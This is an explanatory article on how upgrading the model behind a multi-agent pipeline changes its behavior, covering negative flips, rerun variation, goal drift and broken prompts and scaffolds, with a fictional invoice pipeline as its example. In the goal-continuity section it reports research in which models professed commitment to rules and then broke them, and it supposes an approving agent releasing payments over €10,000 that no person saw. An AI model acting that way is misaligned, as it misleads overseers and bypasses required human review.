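# Behavioral drift when the model behind a deployed multi-agent pipeline is upgraded

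## What a multi-agent pipeline consists of and what an upgrade replaces

A multi-agent pipeline is a set of software agents, each running on a large language model, that pass work to one another to produce a common result. Each agent has its own role, instructions and tools. The models change often. OpenAI's *Changelog* for developers lists GPT-5.6 in July 2026, GPT-6 in September and GPT-6.2 in November. An operator who upgrades the model in a working pipeline usually keeps the roles, prompts, tools and records as they were, and expects the pipeline to do the same job better. But the pipeline may start to decide some cases differently, and the operator may not look for the difference because the instructions haven't changed.

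A company might use four agents to process its supplier invoices. The reading agent extracts the supplier name, amount, due date and order number from a scanned invoice. The checking agent compares these with the purchase order and the delivery record. The approving agent releases the invoice, holds it or sends it to a person, and the payment agent picks a date and queues the transfer. All four read and add to a shared notes file, with entries like "Supplier 212 bills freight separately, accept up to 3%".

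The company is fictional, but comparable systems are in use. *MADP* (Gosmar and Zenezini, 2026) describes a document pipeline with five components in sequence. By January 2026 it had handled 926 of 955 real documents without falling back on older text-recognition software or manual entry. In this pipeline, a small image classifier sorts invoices by supplier and a language model extracts the fields, so replacing the language model would not change the sorting.

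### The parts

The model takes text and images as input and produces text, including requests to use a tool. The model itself keeps no memory between calls, so each input must include any information about Supplier 212 that the call requires.

The scaffold is the code, tools, prompts and control loop that turn a model into an agent. Many papers call it the harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, counts everything except the model as harness. It traces the popular formula "agent = model + harness" to a series of engineering articles from early 2026. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) lists the harness's contents as instructions, tool descriptions, the logic for handing work over, automatic checks around the model, and the rules for which model gets which subtask. The invoice company's scaffold includes the tool that looks up purchase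 orders and a hard-coded check that blocks transfers to unknown bank accounts.

Scaffolds change too, and faster than models do. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that a scaffold update can alter the available tools or the stopping condition while the model stays the same. A company that ships a new scaffold and a new model in the same week will have trouble telling which one changed its approvals.

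External state consists of the role descriptions, standing rules and memory that the operator keeps outside the model and reloads after a swap. Here it includes the approving agent's role text, a rule that every invoice above €10,000 goes to a person, and the notes file. The line between external state and the scaffold is a little blurry because the rules reach the model inside a prompt. Roughly, the template that assembles the prompt is part of the scaffold, and the company's text inserted into it is external state.

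The pipeline also includes the messages agents send each other, such as "order 4471 matches, freight 2% over". *A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (2026) describes a payment system that keeps messages separate from the variables its agents share. That distinction is useful here too, because an operator can copy the notes file to the new setup, but next week's messages will come from whichever model is running then.

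### What a swap replaces

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, write an agent as a triple:

A = (M, Σ, P)

M is the language model. Σ (sigma) is the external state, and P is the interaction protocol, meaning the task specification, the prompt format and the way the prompt frames the situation. A model swap replaces M with another model M′ and touches nothing else:

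A′ = (M′, Σ, P)

They do not mention tools or the control loop in their description of P, but a pure model swap leaves those unchanged too. An upgrade is a swap to a newer model that is meant to be better.

A pipeline of four agents has four triples, and the notes file appears in every Σ. If all four agents run on one model, an upgrade replaces every M at once, but agents often run on different models. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee, 2026) simulates business events at the software company SAP with registries of up to 200 agents. It uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 for planning and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 for simple checks. An operator of such a system can upgrade one model without changing the other.

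The notation fits a single agent well but a pipeline less well. If only the reading agent gets a new model, the checking agent's triple stays identical, but the agent's input changes because M′ now writes the messages it receives. The notes file raises a different problem. Kang and colleagues gave all their models the same prewritten state, and they caution that state built up through work with one particular model could carry over differently. That caution applies to the invoice company's notes, because the old model wrote most of them.

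Zhao and Zhao (2026) draw the line differently in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*. They define the lasting agent as its identity, memory and "body" of code, prompts and tools, and treat the model, harness and host machine as replaceable. In one case they moved a working agent to another machine and, separately, from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude, and it kept its memory and the identifiers of its old tasks. They note that this mechanical continuity does not establish equivalent behavior. After a swap, the invoice company could find every queued invoice and its notes in place, but the approving agent could release invoices it used to hold.

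### How a swap comes about

The operator may choose to upgrade because the new model is cheaper or handles more cases. This kind of upgrade is easier to manage because the operator knows the date and can test beforehand.

The model can also change through an alias, a model name that the provider can point at a newer version. OpenAI updated the model behind the name "chat-latest" on October 7 and again on November 24, 2026. It tells developers to expect regular updates and recommends other models for production use. A company whose code requests "chat-latest" gets a new M without changing its code.

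The provider may also retire the old version. Under the policy in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, customers get at least 60 days' notice, after which requests to the retired model fail. But customers may not always get that notice. On June 12, 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model abruptly for all customers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the model returned about two weeks later. In the meantime, any pipeline running on Fable 5 had to switch to another model or stop.

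Finally, the model can change while work is under way. One cause is a router, a component that picks a model for each request, for example by price or availability. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) describes model changes in mid-conversation as routine in deployed systems and lists upgrades, routing between providers and fallbacks as the causes. Users also switch models by hand. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) explains that users of coding agents move up to a stronger model when a cheap one gets stuck, and down again once the hard part seems finished.

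Fallback models can be easy to overlook. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes an optional setting that passes a request to another Claude model when a safety filter declines it. Later requests in the same conversation can then go straight to that model for about an hour. A log that records only the requested model will be wrong for all of these requests, but the response includes the name of the model that answered.

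Behavior can also change without a model swap. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding fault that had degraded how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna handled pictures, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. A reading agent that works from scans could have begun to read amounts differently that day, even though the model name stayed the same.

### Behavioral drift, rerun variation and goal drift

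Language models can give different outputs for the same input, so a changed decision after a model swap is weak evidence that the swap caused it. Rerun variation is the difference between repeated runs of an unchanged system. Behavioral drift, following Kang and colleagues, is a change in behavior after a model swap that exceeds rerun variation. To measure it, they run the original agent twice in separate sessions and use the gap between the two results as the floor. They then run the agent with the new model and count a difference from the original as drift if it is larger than the floor and its confidence interval excludes zero.

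Outcomes can vary substantially between runs even when the model stays the same. *WatchPoint* (2026) incidentally measured this variation on web-programming tasks. Two of its test configurations differed only in a simulated user who steps in after a failed first attempt, so the first attempts should have matched. Both ran at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always picks its most probable next word, but 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed on the first attempt in one run and failed in the other. Some operators can no longer choose this setting, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rejects custom temperatures and Anthropic removed the parameter from the October 2026 version of its API.

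*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports that, on a set of hard coding tasks, the median share of tasks with a changed outcome was 13% for a plain rerun, 13% for a new scaffold and 26% for a new model. A model swap therefore changes more outcomes than run-to-run variation does. But an operator who attributes every changed outcome on difficult cases to the new model is overcounting substantially, because a plain rerun also changes outcomes.

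Inside a pipeline, rerun variation can also be mistaken for the effect of changing an agent that cannot influence the result. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a multi-agent system that ranks possible rare diseases for a patient, and reports tests that removed agents that run after the ranking agent and therefore cannot affect the ranking. Accuracy still shifted, because every rerun called the ranking agent afresh. In one comparison, the top-ranked diagnosis went from right to wrong, or the reverse, for 57 of 624 patients. The paper concludes that differences of 1 to 2.5 percentage points between single runs are within what resampling that one agent produces. Someone who had swapped a downstream agent's model instead of removing the agent could easily have blamed the new model for those 57 changes.

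Goal drift is an agent's departure from its assigned goal during a run, with the same model throughout. For example, an approving agent might check every delivery record in the morning but mainly try to clear the queue by the four-hundredth invoice. Detecting this requires comparing early and late decisions within a run, rather than comparing the old and new versions on the same invoices, as one would for behavioral drift. A problem similar to goal drift is well documented. Kang and colleagues cite an audit of 2,008 long conversations in which no model reliably kept its assigned persona, even though no model was swapped. Goal drift and behavioral drift can also combine, since a new model may start out behaving exactly like the old one but depart from its goal sooner. A comparison that uses only the first twenty invoices of the day would miss that.

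### Goal continuity

Plenty of behavioral drift is harmless. The company will hardly care if the new approving agent writes shorter explanations. It cares about goal continuity, the degree to which the pipeline pursues the same ends within the same limits after a swap as before, and gives those ends the same priority when they conflict.

All of this has to be observable in the agent's actions. The role text is the same before and after the swap, so it cannot show whether the goal survived. Asking the agent is not much better. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, every model's output expressed strong commitment to the rules, including in the runs where the model went on to break one.

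For the invoice company, the end is to pay what it owes, correctly and on time, and ordinary invoices are enough to test that. Testing limits such as the €10,000 rule takes invoices close to the line, for example one for €9,900 followed by one for €300 from the same supplier on the same order. Priorities are the hardest to see. Suppose an invoice is due today, the supplier charges a €400 late fee, and the delivery record is missing. The old approving agent held such invoices, and the new one pays them. Both pay on time when they can and both ask for delivery records, so their decisions differ only when these two aims conflict, which may happen a few times a month.

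The old version's behavior is not automatically the standard, either. If the old agent used to let some €12,000 invoices through, the company would be glad to lose that habit. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change*, treat the old agent as useful evidence but not as ground truth. They would have the operator sort requirements into those to preserve, transform, add or retire before judging the new version. I think this is

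 the sensible order of work, since a list drawn up after seeing the new results tends to fit them.

A better average score does not show whether the upgrade preserved the goal. Averages hide changes that cancel out. *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate web pages, reports that two runs of GPT-5 mini with the same setup both passed 52.5% of tasks, yet 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome between them. A small gain can also be noise. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), an unchanged baseline agent solved 88 of 100 tasks in one run and 91 in another, failing six it had solved before and solving nine it had failed.

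An upgrade can improve a model's overall score and also change the kind of errors it makes. Gosmar and Zenezini compared several models for extracting fields from business documents. On F1, a score that combines precision and recall, Mistral-Small beat DeepSeek-OCR by 92.9% to 88.5%. It missed far fewer fields, but its precision was lower, 89.8% against 96.8%, so a larger share of the values it filled in were wrong. A company that moved from DeepSeek-OCR to Mistral-Small would have a reading agent that is better on average but passes more false entries to the checking agent. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether a blank amount or a wrong amount does more harm, which F1 doesn't measure.

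Kang and colleagues separate three claims an operator might make: that the model performs well, that the external state improves its performance, and that behavior stays the same after the swap. The first two can be true while the third is false. Liu and colleagues note that a recipient may need a particular obligation to hold regardless of gains elsewhere. Suppose the new approving agent handles 97 invoices in 100 correctly, up from the old agent's 94, but its three mistakes are payments above €10,000 that no person saw. The company's accuracy has improved, but the pipeline no longer reliably enforces the rule that a person must see payments of that size.

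## How much behavior changes between model versions

In 2023, some users of GPT-4 suspected that OpenAI's updates were making it worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, sent the same prompts to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. In their best-known test, they asked each version to think step by step and say whether a number was prime, using 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4 got 84.0% right in March and 51.1% in June, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

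The June version of GPT-4 had stopped working through the problem. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4, the length of "[No]", and it called nearly 99% of the numbers composite. Its accuracy fell, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2% on the same questions. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou says it is very difficult to tell in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

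### Changed behavior or lost capability

In the AI Snake Oil post *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that capability and behavior are different. A model gets its capabilities from pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat. Later fine-tuning strongly affects how the model responds to a given prompt, so it can keep a capability but stop showing it.

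Narayanan and Kapoor also objected that the first version of the paper tested only primes, as TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023) recounts. The March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "composite", so a change in default guess looked like a collapse in accuracy. When Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 composites, the decline disappeared. By October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) had concluded that there was no evidence of lost capability, but that behavior had changed and users needed slightly different prompts to get the same results.

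Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March to 51% in June when it was instructed to think step by step. A model that always answers "prime" would score 50% on their balanced test set, so the March version was doing more than guessing, at least on these questions. Without the instruction, accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%. The instruction added 24.4 points in March but 0.1 in June, and this lost benefit accounts for about three quarters of the 33-point drop.

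A second math task fits the objection even better. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 how many "happy numbers" (defined by repeatedly summing the squares of their digits) lie in a given interval. Its accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2% with step-by-step prompting but rose from 27.0% to 32.0% without it.

The clearest case is programming. On 50 easy problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests exactly as delivered fell from 52% in the March version to 10% in the June version. The June version had started to wrap its code in formatting marks, which display well in a chat window but stop the program from running. With the marks removed, the June version passed 70% and the March version still passed 52%, so the model's programming had improved.

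I think the objection is right about code and mostly right about the math tasks. To settle it for primes, someone would need to find a prompt that makes the June version reason again and see whether the score recovers.

Whether an upgrade removed a capability or only changed the model's behavior mainly affects how an operator repairs the pipeline. If the capability is still there, a new prompt may bring it back, but the pipeline gets worse results until someone writes that prompt. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer yes or no in square brackets, and compliance fell from 99.5% in March to 0.5% in June because the June version capitalized the first letter. A script that accepts only lowercase answers would have rejected nearly all of the June output.

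Improvements can be misleading in the same way. On questions that required several Wikipedia searches, the exact-match rate of an off-the-shelf agent running on GPT-4 rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In one example from the paper, the March version found the right answer but didn't put it in the format the agent's code expected, so the agent returned an error.

### Counting the cases that break

On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Between 4.2% and 8.2% of all questions must therefore have gone from right to wrong. The upper figure applies if none of the changes were from one wrong answer to another.

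A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Suppose the invoice company runs 1,000 past invoices through both versions of its approving agent. The old version decides 900 correctly and the new one 930:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 |

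Accuracy rises by 3 points, which is the 70 positive flips minus the 40 negative ones, divided by 1,000. The negative flip rate has two definitions in the literature. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, divide by all cases:

negative flips / all cases = 40 / 1,000 = 4.0%

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the cases that the old version got right:

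negative flips / formerly correct cases = 40 / 900 = 4.4%

The second definition is closer to what the company's staff would notice, since it gives the chance that something that used to work no longer does. The two rates are close here because the old version was right 90% of the time, but they can differ by a factor of four for a weak model.

The gain of 3 points is consistent with anywhere from 0 to 70 negative flips. The maximum is 70 because each negative flip is an error by the new version, which makes only 70 errors. A very accurate new version can therefore have only a few negative flips.

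Computing either rate requires knowing the right answers, and neither rate counts a change from one wrong answer to another. Suppose the old reading agent misread a €1,240 invoice as €1,210, and the new one misreads it as €12,400. This change isn't a negative flip, though the new error is much worse. Echterhoff and colleagues propose counting such cases too, arguing that users learn to work around familiar mistakes.

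Changes in free text are harder to measure, because a summary is rarely just right or wrong. Echterhoff and colleagues scored each summary by its word overlap with a reference. When they moved from Llama 1 to Llama 2, the average score rose slightly, but 49% of dialogue summaries scored lower. I wouldn't read much into the 49%, since changing a single word can lower the score.

### Why an unchanged rerun must be the control

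Some of the 40 negative flips in the example may be rerun variation. Suppose a second run of the old version also gets 900 right, but fails on 25 that the first run got right and succeeds on 25 that it got wrong. Then the upgrade produces about 15 more negative flips than the rerun, and only this excess is evidence of behavioral drift.

Real reruns can differ by this much or more. *What Does a Harness Buy?* reports a median flip rate of 13% for plain reruns, counting flips in both directions. Liu and colleagues cite this figure to argue that operators should use an unchanged rerun as the control when judging whether a repair to an agent worked.

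Neither the 13% for reruns nor the 26% for model swaps transfers directly to an upgrade. Only about a tenth of the 70 model swaps compared two models from the same vendor, so the 26% mostly reflects changes of vendor. The 13% comes from 45 software repairs that annotators had expected to take a person more than an hour. On 445 easier tasks, reruns of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash changed only 6% to 8% of outcomes. The rerun rate also depends on the model. Without the two unusually consistent Claude Opus models, the median on the hard tasks rises to about 16%. An operator therefore has to measure the rerun rate on its own cases with its own model.

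Chen and colleagues reran the same model version on part of their data to measure how much answers varied without an upgrade. Between March and June, GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to a set of opinion-poll questions. Two runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8% of the questions, and two runs of the June version disagreed on 7.0%, so most of the difference between versions was real drift. The paper doesn't report this control for every task, so some of the 12.2% of medical answers that changed could reflect variation between runs.

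A single rerun estimates how many cases flip by chance, but the operator needs several runs of each version to tell which ones. Sheng and Lu mention a method by Cacioli (2026) that samples each case repeatedly and tests whether the change is larger than the model's own variation. If the old agent approved an invoice correctly in ten runs out of ten and the new one did so in two out of ten, that is clearly a problem, but a drop from six to five probably isn't.

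### How often upgrades break correct answers

In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) studied models that read a query and a passage from search results and grade the passage's relevance from 0 to 3. They compared these grades with human grades. The task resembles the checking agent's, which is also to compare two texts and give a verdict. Yu and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and tested successive versions from six model lines: Gemini Flash, Gemini Flash Lite, GPT Mini, GPT Nano, Qwen and Llama. They counted a regression whenever the older version matched the human grade exactly and the newer one didn't.

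Newer versions were not consistently better. With a prompt that asks for the grade directly, upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 raised accuracy but had a regression rate of 6.7%. Going back from 3.1 to 3 had a rate of 21.8%. Upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini had a rate of 28.0% with the same prompt and 11.5% with a rubric-based prompt. The smallest rate highlighted was 2.3%, for the small step between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash.

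Yu and colleagues sometimes describe these rates as shares of the older version's correct judgments, but their accuracy figures only fit shares of all judgments. Llama 3 matched the human grade in about 23% of cases and Llama 3.1 in about 38%. That 15-point gain equals the 21.8% of judgments the upgrade corrected minus the 6.7% it broke. The upgrade therefore broke more than a quarter of the judgments that Llama 3 had got right. By the same conversion, GPT-5 Mini got wrong nearly half of the judgments that GPT-4o Mini had got right, and Gemini 3.8 Flash got wrong about 5% of those its predecessor had got right.

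Any upgrade that improves accuracy will produce this gap between upgrading and downgrading, because every positive flip (a wrong answer that becomes right) becomes a negative flip when the upgrade is reversed. The gap still matters to anyone who wants to save money by moving to an older model.

To check for rerun variation, Yu and colleagues ran each Gemini version three times on one of the two datasets. Average accuracy barely moved, but individual judgments could still have flipped and canceled out in the average. Some of the 2.3% may therefore be noise, but a rate of 28% on a model whose accuracy fell by about 20 points can't be.

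They also examined why Gemini Flash regressed, using Gemini 3.8 Flash to categorize the failures and checking a sample of 50 by hand. With the direct prompt, the newer version gave too much weight to one keyword or detail in the largest group of failures (31%). With the rubric, 18% of failures had sound written reasoning but a final grade that contradicted it. This last group fits Narayanan and Kapoor's point, since the model had apparently interpreted the passage correctly and still gave the wrong grade.

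Sheng and Lu measured five upgrades of small open-weight models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions, math and programming. They always took the most probable next word, which makes the answers reproducible, so rerun variation should play little part. A selection of their results shows how loosely the average and the flips are connected:

| Upgrade | Task | Change in accuracy | Formerly correct answers lost |
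|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | Grade-school math | +3.1 points | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Grade-school math | +4.8 points | 85 of 1,047 (8.1%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | Short Python programs | +2.8 points | 40 of 296 (13.5%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | Grade-school math | +12.7 points | 132 of 559 (23.6%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Multiple-choice exam | −0.6 points | 277 of 951 (29.1%) |
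| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | Harder math | +1.8 points | 248 of 449 (55.2%) |

Llama 3.1 and Llama 3 have about the same average score on the exam, but Llama 3.1 got 277 questions wrong that Llama 3 had answered correctly, and got roughly 260 right that Llama 3 had missed.

The highest rates come from models that did poorly on their tests. Llama 3 got only about a third of the exam questions right and had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so many of its correct answers were probably close to guesses. Qwen2.5 solved about nine in ten of the grade-school problems, and its successor still solved nearly all of those. An invoice company whose agent is right 95% of the time should expect a rate nearer the top of the table than the bottom. But at 10,000 invoices a month, a loss of 2.6% still means the new agent would get about 250 invoices wrong that the old one would have handled correctly.

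### Predicting which cases break

An operator who could predict which cases would flip could send them to a person or back to the old model. Sheng and Lu tested several signals for predicting flips. One is the new model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. Others compare the two versions, for example by how much the probabilities they assign to the same text differ or how far their internal representations of it have diverged. They scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen flipped case above a randomly chosen unflipped one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

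No signal worked in every case. On the multiple-choice exam, the new model's confidence scored well, at 0.82 to 0.85. On harder math and on code, comparing the two versions often helped. For one Gemma upgrade on a coding test, confidence scored about 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Sheng and Lu suggest that confidence captures most of the risk in a multiple-choice answer because the answer depends on a single choice, while a program that the model writes fluently and confidently can fail because of one line. Combining several signals rarely beat the best single one.

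The good scores also apply only to cases where the old model is already known to have been right, information that a live system doesn't have. Without it, confidence on the multiple-choice exam drops to between 0.59 and 0.63.

Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. When they chose the requests by comparing the two versions, this repaired 27% to 31% of the negative flips in three examples. But the old model also got some of these requests wrong when the new one would have got them right. Only one example showed a clear net gain, of three tasks on a test of 164 programming tasks (1.8 points). They had also picked the risk signals after seeing the results.

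Most operators couldn't use these signals anyway, because closed models available only through an API don't expose the internal states and output probabilities that the signals require. The invoice company has to run its cases through both versions and compare the results.

### Habits that disappear and return

Some changes don't show up as wrong answers. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, Jacopin (2026) asked twelve models, nine of them versions of Claude, to write a priority queue, a structure that always returns the most urgent item first. The prompt included tests, and Jacopin counted how many remained in the output.

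In Python, the tests were doctests, short examples inside a function's documentation that a program can run and check. Claude Haiku 3 kept all of them, Haiku 3.5 kept none, and Haiku 4.5 kept all again. In Rust, Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 wrote working code but left out all 28 tests, while Opus 4.6 kept them.

Testing whether the program works would have missed the change in Opus, because the code was correct each time. Comparing Haiku 3 with Haiku 4.5 would have shown no difference, even though the version between them behaved the opposite way. A team that went through both Haiku upgrades might have added a step to restore the tests after the first upgrade, then found duplicate tests after the second.

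The study covers a single programming task, so it can't show how common such reversals are. The Rust results for the three older Opus models come from one attempt each. The habit was also narrow, since Opus 4.5 kept all 26 tests in a separate experiment that used another Python format. The evidence for Opus 4.6 is better. Over ten runs at temperature 0, it wrote six different versions of the Rust program, and every one kept all the tests and passed them. Comparing the raw text of those runs would have falsely suggested that the behavior had changed.

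### Training a new version to avoid flips

A provider can try to prevent negative flips during training. Earlier remedies included combining several models, or using the old model as a teacher for the new one, which is called distillation. MUSCLE, which Echterhoff and colleagues published in 2024, adapts distillation to language models. It applies to models specialized for one task with an adapter, a small set of weights added to a general base model.

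When the base model changes, the company first trains a new adapter in the usual way. MUSCLE then copies this adapter and trains the copy further on the same task data. For each word in the training text, the method checks whether the copy predicts the correct next word. If it does, training pulls the copy toward the new model's predictions. If it doesn't, training pulls it toward the old model's. The quantity to minimize is the average over all words of:

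m × KL(old, copy) + (1 − m) × KL(new, copy)

Here m is 1 where the copy is wrong and 0 where it is right, and KL measures how far the copy's predicted probabilities are from those of the old or new model. The idea is that the old model is most useful where the new one is wrong.

MUSCLE's best result was on the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, measured with a multiple-choice test of language understanding. An ordinary update left accuracy almost unchanged at 73%, with negative flips on 10.3% of all cases. MUSCLE cut the flips to 6.1%, a reduction of about 40%, and raised accuracy to 79.5%. Some of that reduction reflects fewer errors overall, but errors fell by only about a quarter, so the method also seems to have specifically preserved the old model's correct answers.

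Echterhoff and colleagues found that MUSCLE helped less when the new model was much better than the old one, because such updates cause fewer negative flips to begin with. For the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 on the same test, MUSCLE slightly raised the rate of negative flips, from 3.1% to 3.3%. On grade-school math, where Phi 1 solved only 3% of the problems, training its successor to behave more like it lowered the successor's accuracy by 3 points. MUSCLE also doesn't handle updates that change the model's vocabulary, and it could carry over the old model's biases. Because it requires the weights of both models, customers who use a closed model through an API can't apply it.

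Sheng and Lu cite a 2026 paper by Ricci and colleagues on reducing negative flips by preserving margins, meaning the right answer's lead over the alternatives. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) addresses a narrower problem, which is how to get a model that answers questions about images to decline the unanswerable ones. It leaves the answering model unchanged and adds a veto, with a threshold that depends on how many originally correct answers the veto would block on a separate set of images. This kind of update can withhold a right answer but can't replace it with a wrong one.

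## Why prompts, tool interfaces and scaffolds stop working

Most operators can't retrain the model they use, so they have to adapt what surrounds it. An upgrade can break the requests that the scaffold sends to the provider, the prompts, or the tools and control loop that were tuned with the old model. Providers can list many of the changes to requests, because their own servers enforce them, but they can't list which parts of a customer's prompts or which tools depended on the old model.

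### Rejected requests and silent changes

A request to a model contains the conversation so far, the available tools, and settings such as how much the model should reason before it answers. A new model may reject a request that worked with the old one, returning a "400" error (the standard web code for an invalid request), or it may accept the request but handle it differently. Three migration guides describe cases of both: OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.6 Sol*, Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*.

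| Model change | What the scaffold does | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 to 5.1 | Forces the model to call a tool | Error |
| Fable 5.1 to 5.2 | Edits earlier messages, then sends back the model's reasoning | Error |
| Fable 5.1 to 5.2 | Keeps an older model as advisor | Error |
| Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 | Leaves out the effort setting | Runs at high effort instead of medium |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 | Leaves out the reasoning setting | Runs at medium, often instead of none |
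| Older GPT models to 5.6 | Puts changing text after a long fixed prompt | Can lose the discount for repeated text |
| Fable 5.2 back to 5.1 | Sends back the model's reasoning | Succeeds, but the older model never sees the reasoning |

When a new model stops accepting forced tool calls, the break is easy to notice but harder to repair. Suppose the invoice company's scaffold forces the approving agent to call a tool named "record decision" after each invoice. Fable 5 accepts this, but Fable 5.1 rejects every request that forces a call. Anthropic advises developers to ask for the call in the prompt instead, and to turn on a strict mode that makes the call match the developer's format. But strict mode only controls the form of a call, so the model could still write "Approved" as plain text and record nothing. The company now needs to check for missing calls, which the old interface made unnecessary.

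A model upgrade can break scaffolds that manage their own conversation history. Claude models return their reasoning in "thinking blocks", which the scaffold sends back so that the model can continue from them. From Fable 5.1 on, a block is valid only if the system prompt, tools and messages before it are unchanged. Many common practices break this condition, such as deleting old tool results to save space, updating the date in the system prompt, or adding a tool mid-conversation. Resending the same request doesn't make the block valid again.

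This error can also appear late, because a conversation fails only after the scaffold has edited it. A test on ten short invoices could pass while the real agent fails in the afternoon, when its history gets long enough to trim. Fable 5.2 checks every request, but with Fable 5.1, Anthropic enforced the rule by default only for accounts created from August 31, 2026. For Fable 5.1, it advised companies whose customers bring their own accounts to test for the error deliberately, because the company's own older account probably wouldn't show it.

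Anthropic's advisor tool lets one model consult another during a task, but the advisor has to be at least as capable as the model it advises. The only permitted advisors for Fable 5.2 are Fable 5.2 itself and Mythos 5.2, so an operator who upgrades the main model to Fable 5.2 also has to replace any weaker advisor.

Anthropic describes both Fable upgrades as mostly drop-in, which seems fair for many customers. Its own products, such as Claude Code and the Claude Agent SDK, keep the history intact. The errors mainly affect companies that build their own requests.

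Silent changes are more worrying because nothing stops the pipeline. A request that omits a setting gets the model's default, and defaults differ between models. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.4 and the smaller "mini" and "nano" models commonly defaulted to no reasoning, while GPT-5.6 defaults to medium. After the upgrade, the same request becomes slower and more expensive, and it may produce different answers. It can also become invalid. In Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's API endpoints, GPT-5.6 supports a developer's own tools only with reasoning set to "none", so an agent that uses such tools there without specifying reasoning ends up with an incompatible combination.

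Explicitly setting reasoning to "none" restores the old combination. An agent that needs both reasoning and tools has to move to OpenAI's newer Responses endpoint, which may mean rewriting the code that stores and returns the conversation. OpenAI warns that quality can drop without any error if that code sends back the assistant's text but leaves out other items, such as records of tool calls.

Other silent changes affect cost more than decisions. Providers store the processed beginning of a prompt and charge less when a later request starts the same way. GPT-5.6 ends the stored part near the latest user or tool message. If a prompt has twenty pages of approval rules followed by a new invoice, the company can therefore miss the discount every time, even though the rules never change. Storing text costs more than sending it normally, so the company would also pay extra for copies it never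 uses. GPT-5.6 can also process images at their original size when the request doesn't specify the level of detail. This would raise the reading agent's bill, but the agent might read small print better.

Anthropic also lists changes in how its models work through a task. In long runs, Fable 5.1 may request one tool call at a time where Fable 5 would have requested several at once. A scaffold that stops an agent after twenty turns could then cut off jobs that used to finish. At low effort, Fable 5.1 answers from memory more often instead of searching. A checking agent that should look up the current VAT rate might instead use a rate from the model's training data, and the result would look normal.

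With Fable 5.2, an instruction such as "answer directly without deliberating" no longer stops the model from thinking at medium effort or above. Thinking counts toward the output length limit, so if the company had set a tight limit and relied on that instruction, the model could reach the limit before writing any text, and the next agent would receive an empty message.

A fallback model can hide an error. If the scaffold sends rejected requests to that model, the pipeline keeps processing invoices, and an operator who watches only for stopped work would conclude that the upgrade went smoothly.

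### Prompts written around one model's habits

A prompt that works well has usually been corrected many times. Someone saw the model make a mistake, added a sentence, and kept it if the mistake went away. The prompt now describes the task and compensates for one model's tendencies. A new model may not need the corrections, may ignore them, or may follow them too literally.

An early study of this problem was by Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*. They used five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, released between March 2022 and September 2023, to classify texts as toxic or not. They tried four prompts on 1,000 online comments and 174 discussions from GitHub, a site for software projects. The update from the March to the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo changed accuracy as follows:

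| Prompt | Online comments | GitHub discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Short instruction before the text | 76.7% → 67.1% | 81.0% → 82.2% |
| Short instruction after the text | 74.3% → 74.5% | 79.9% → 86.2% |
| Detailed definition of toxicity | 91.5% → 92.8% | 86.8% → 85.6% |
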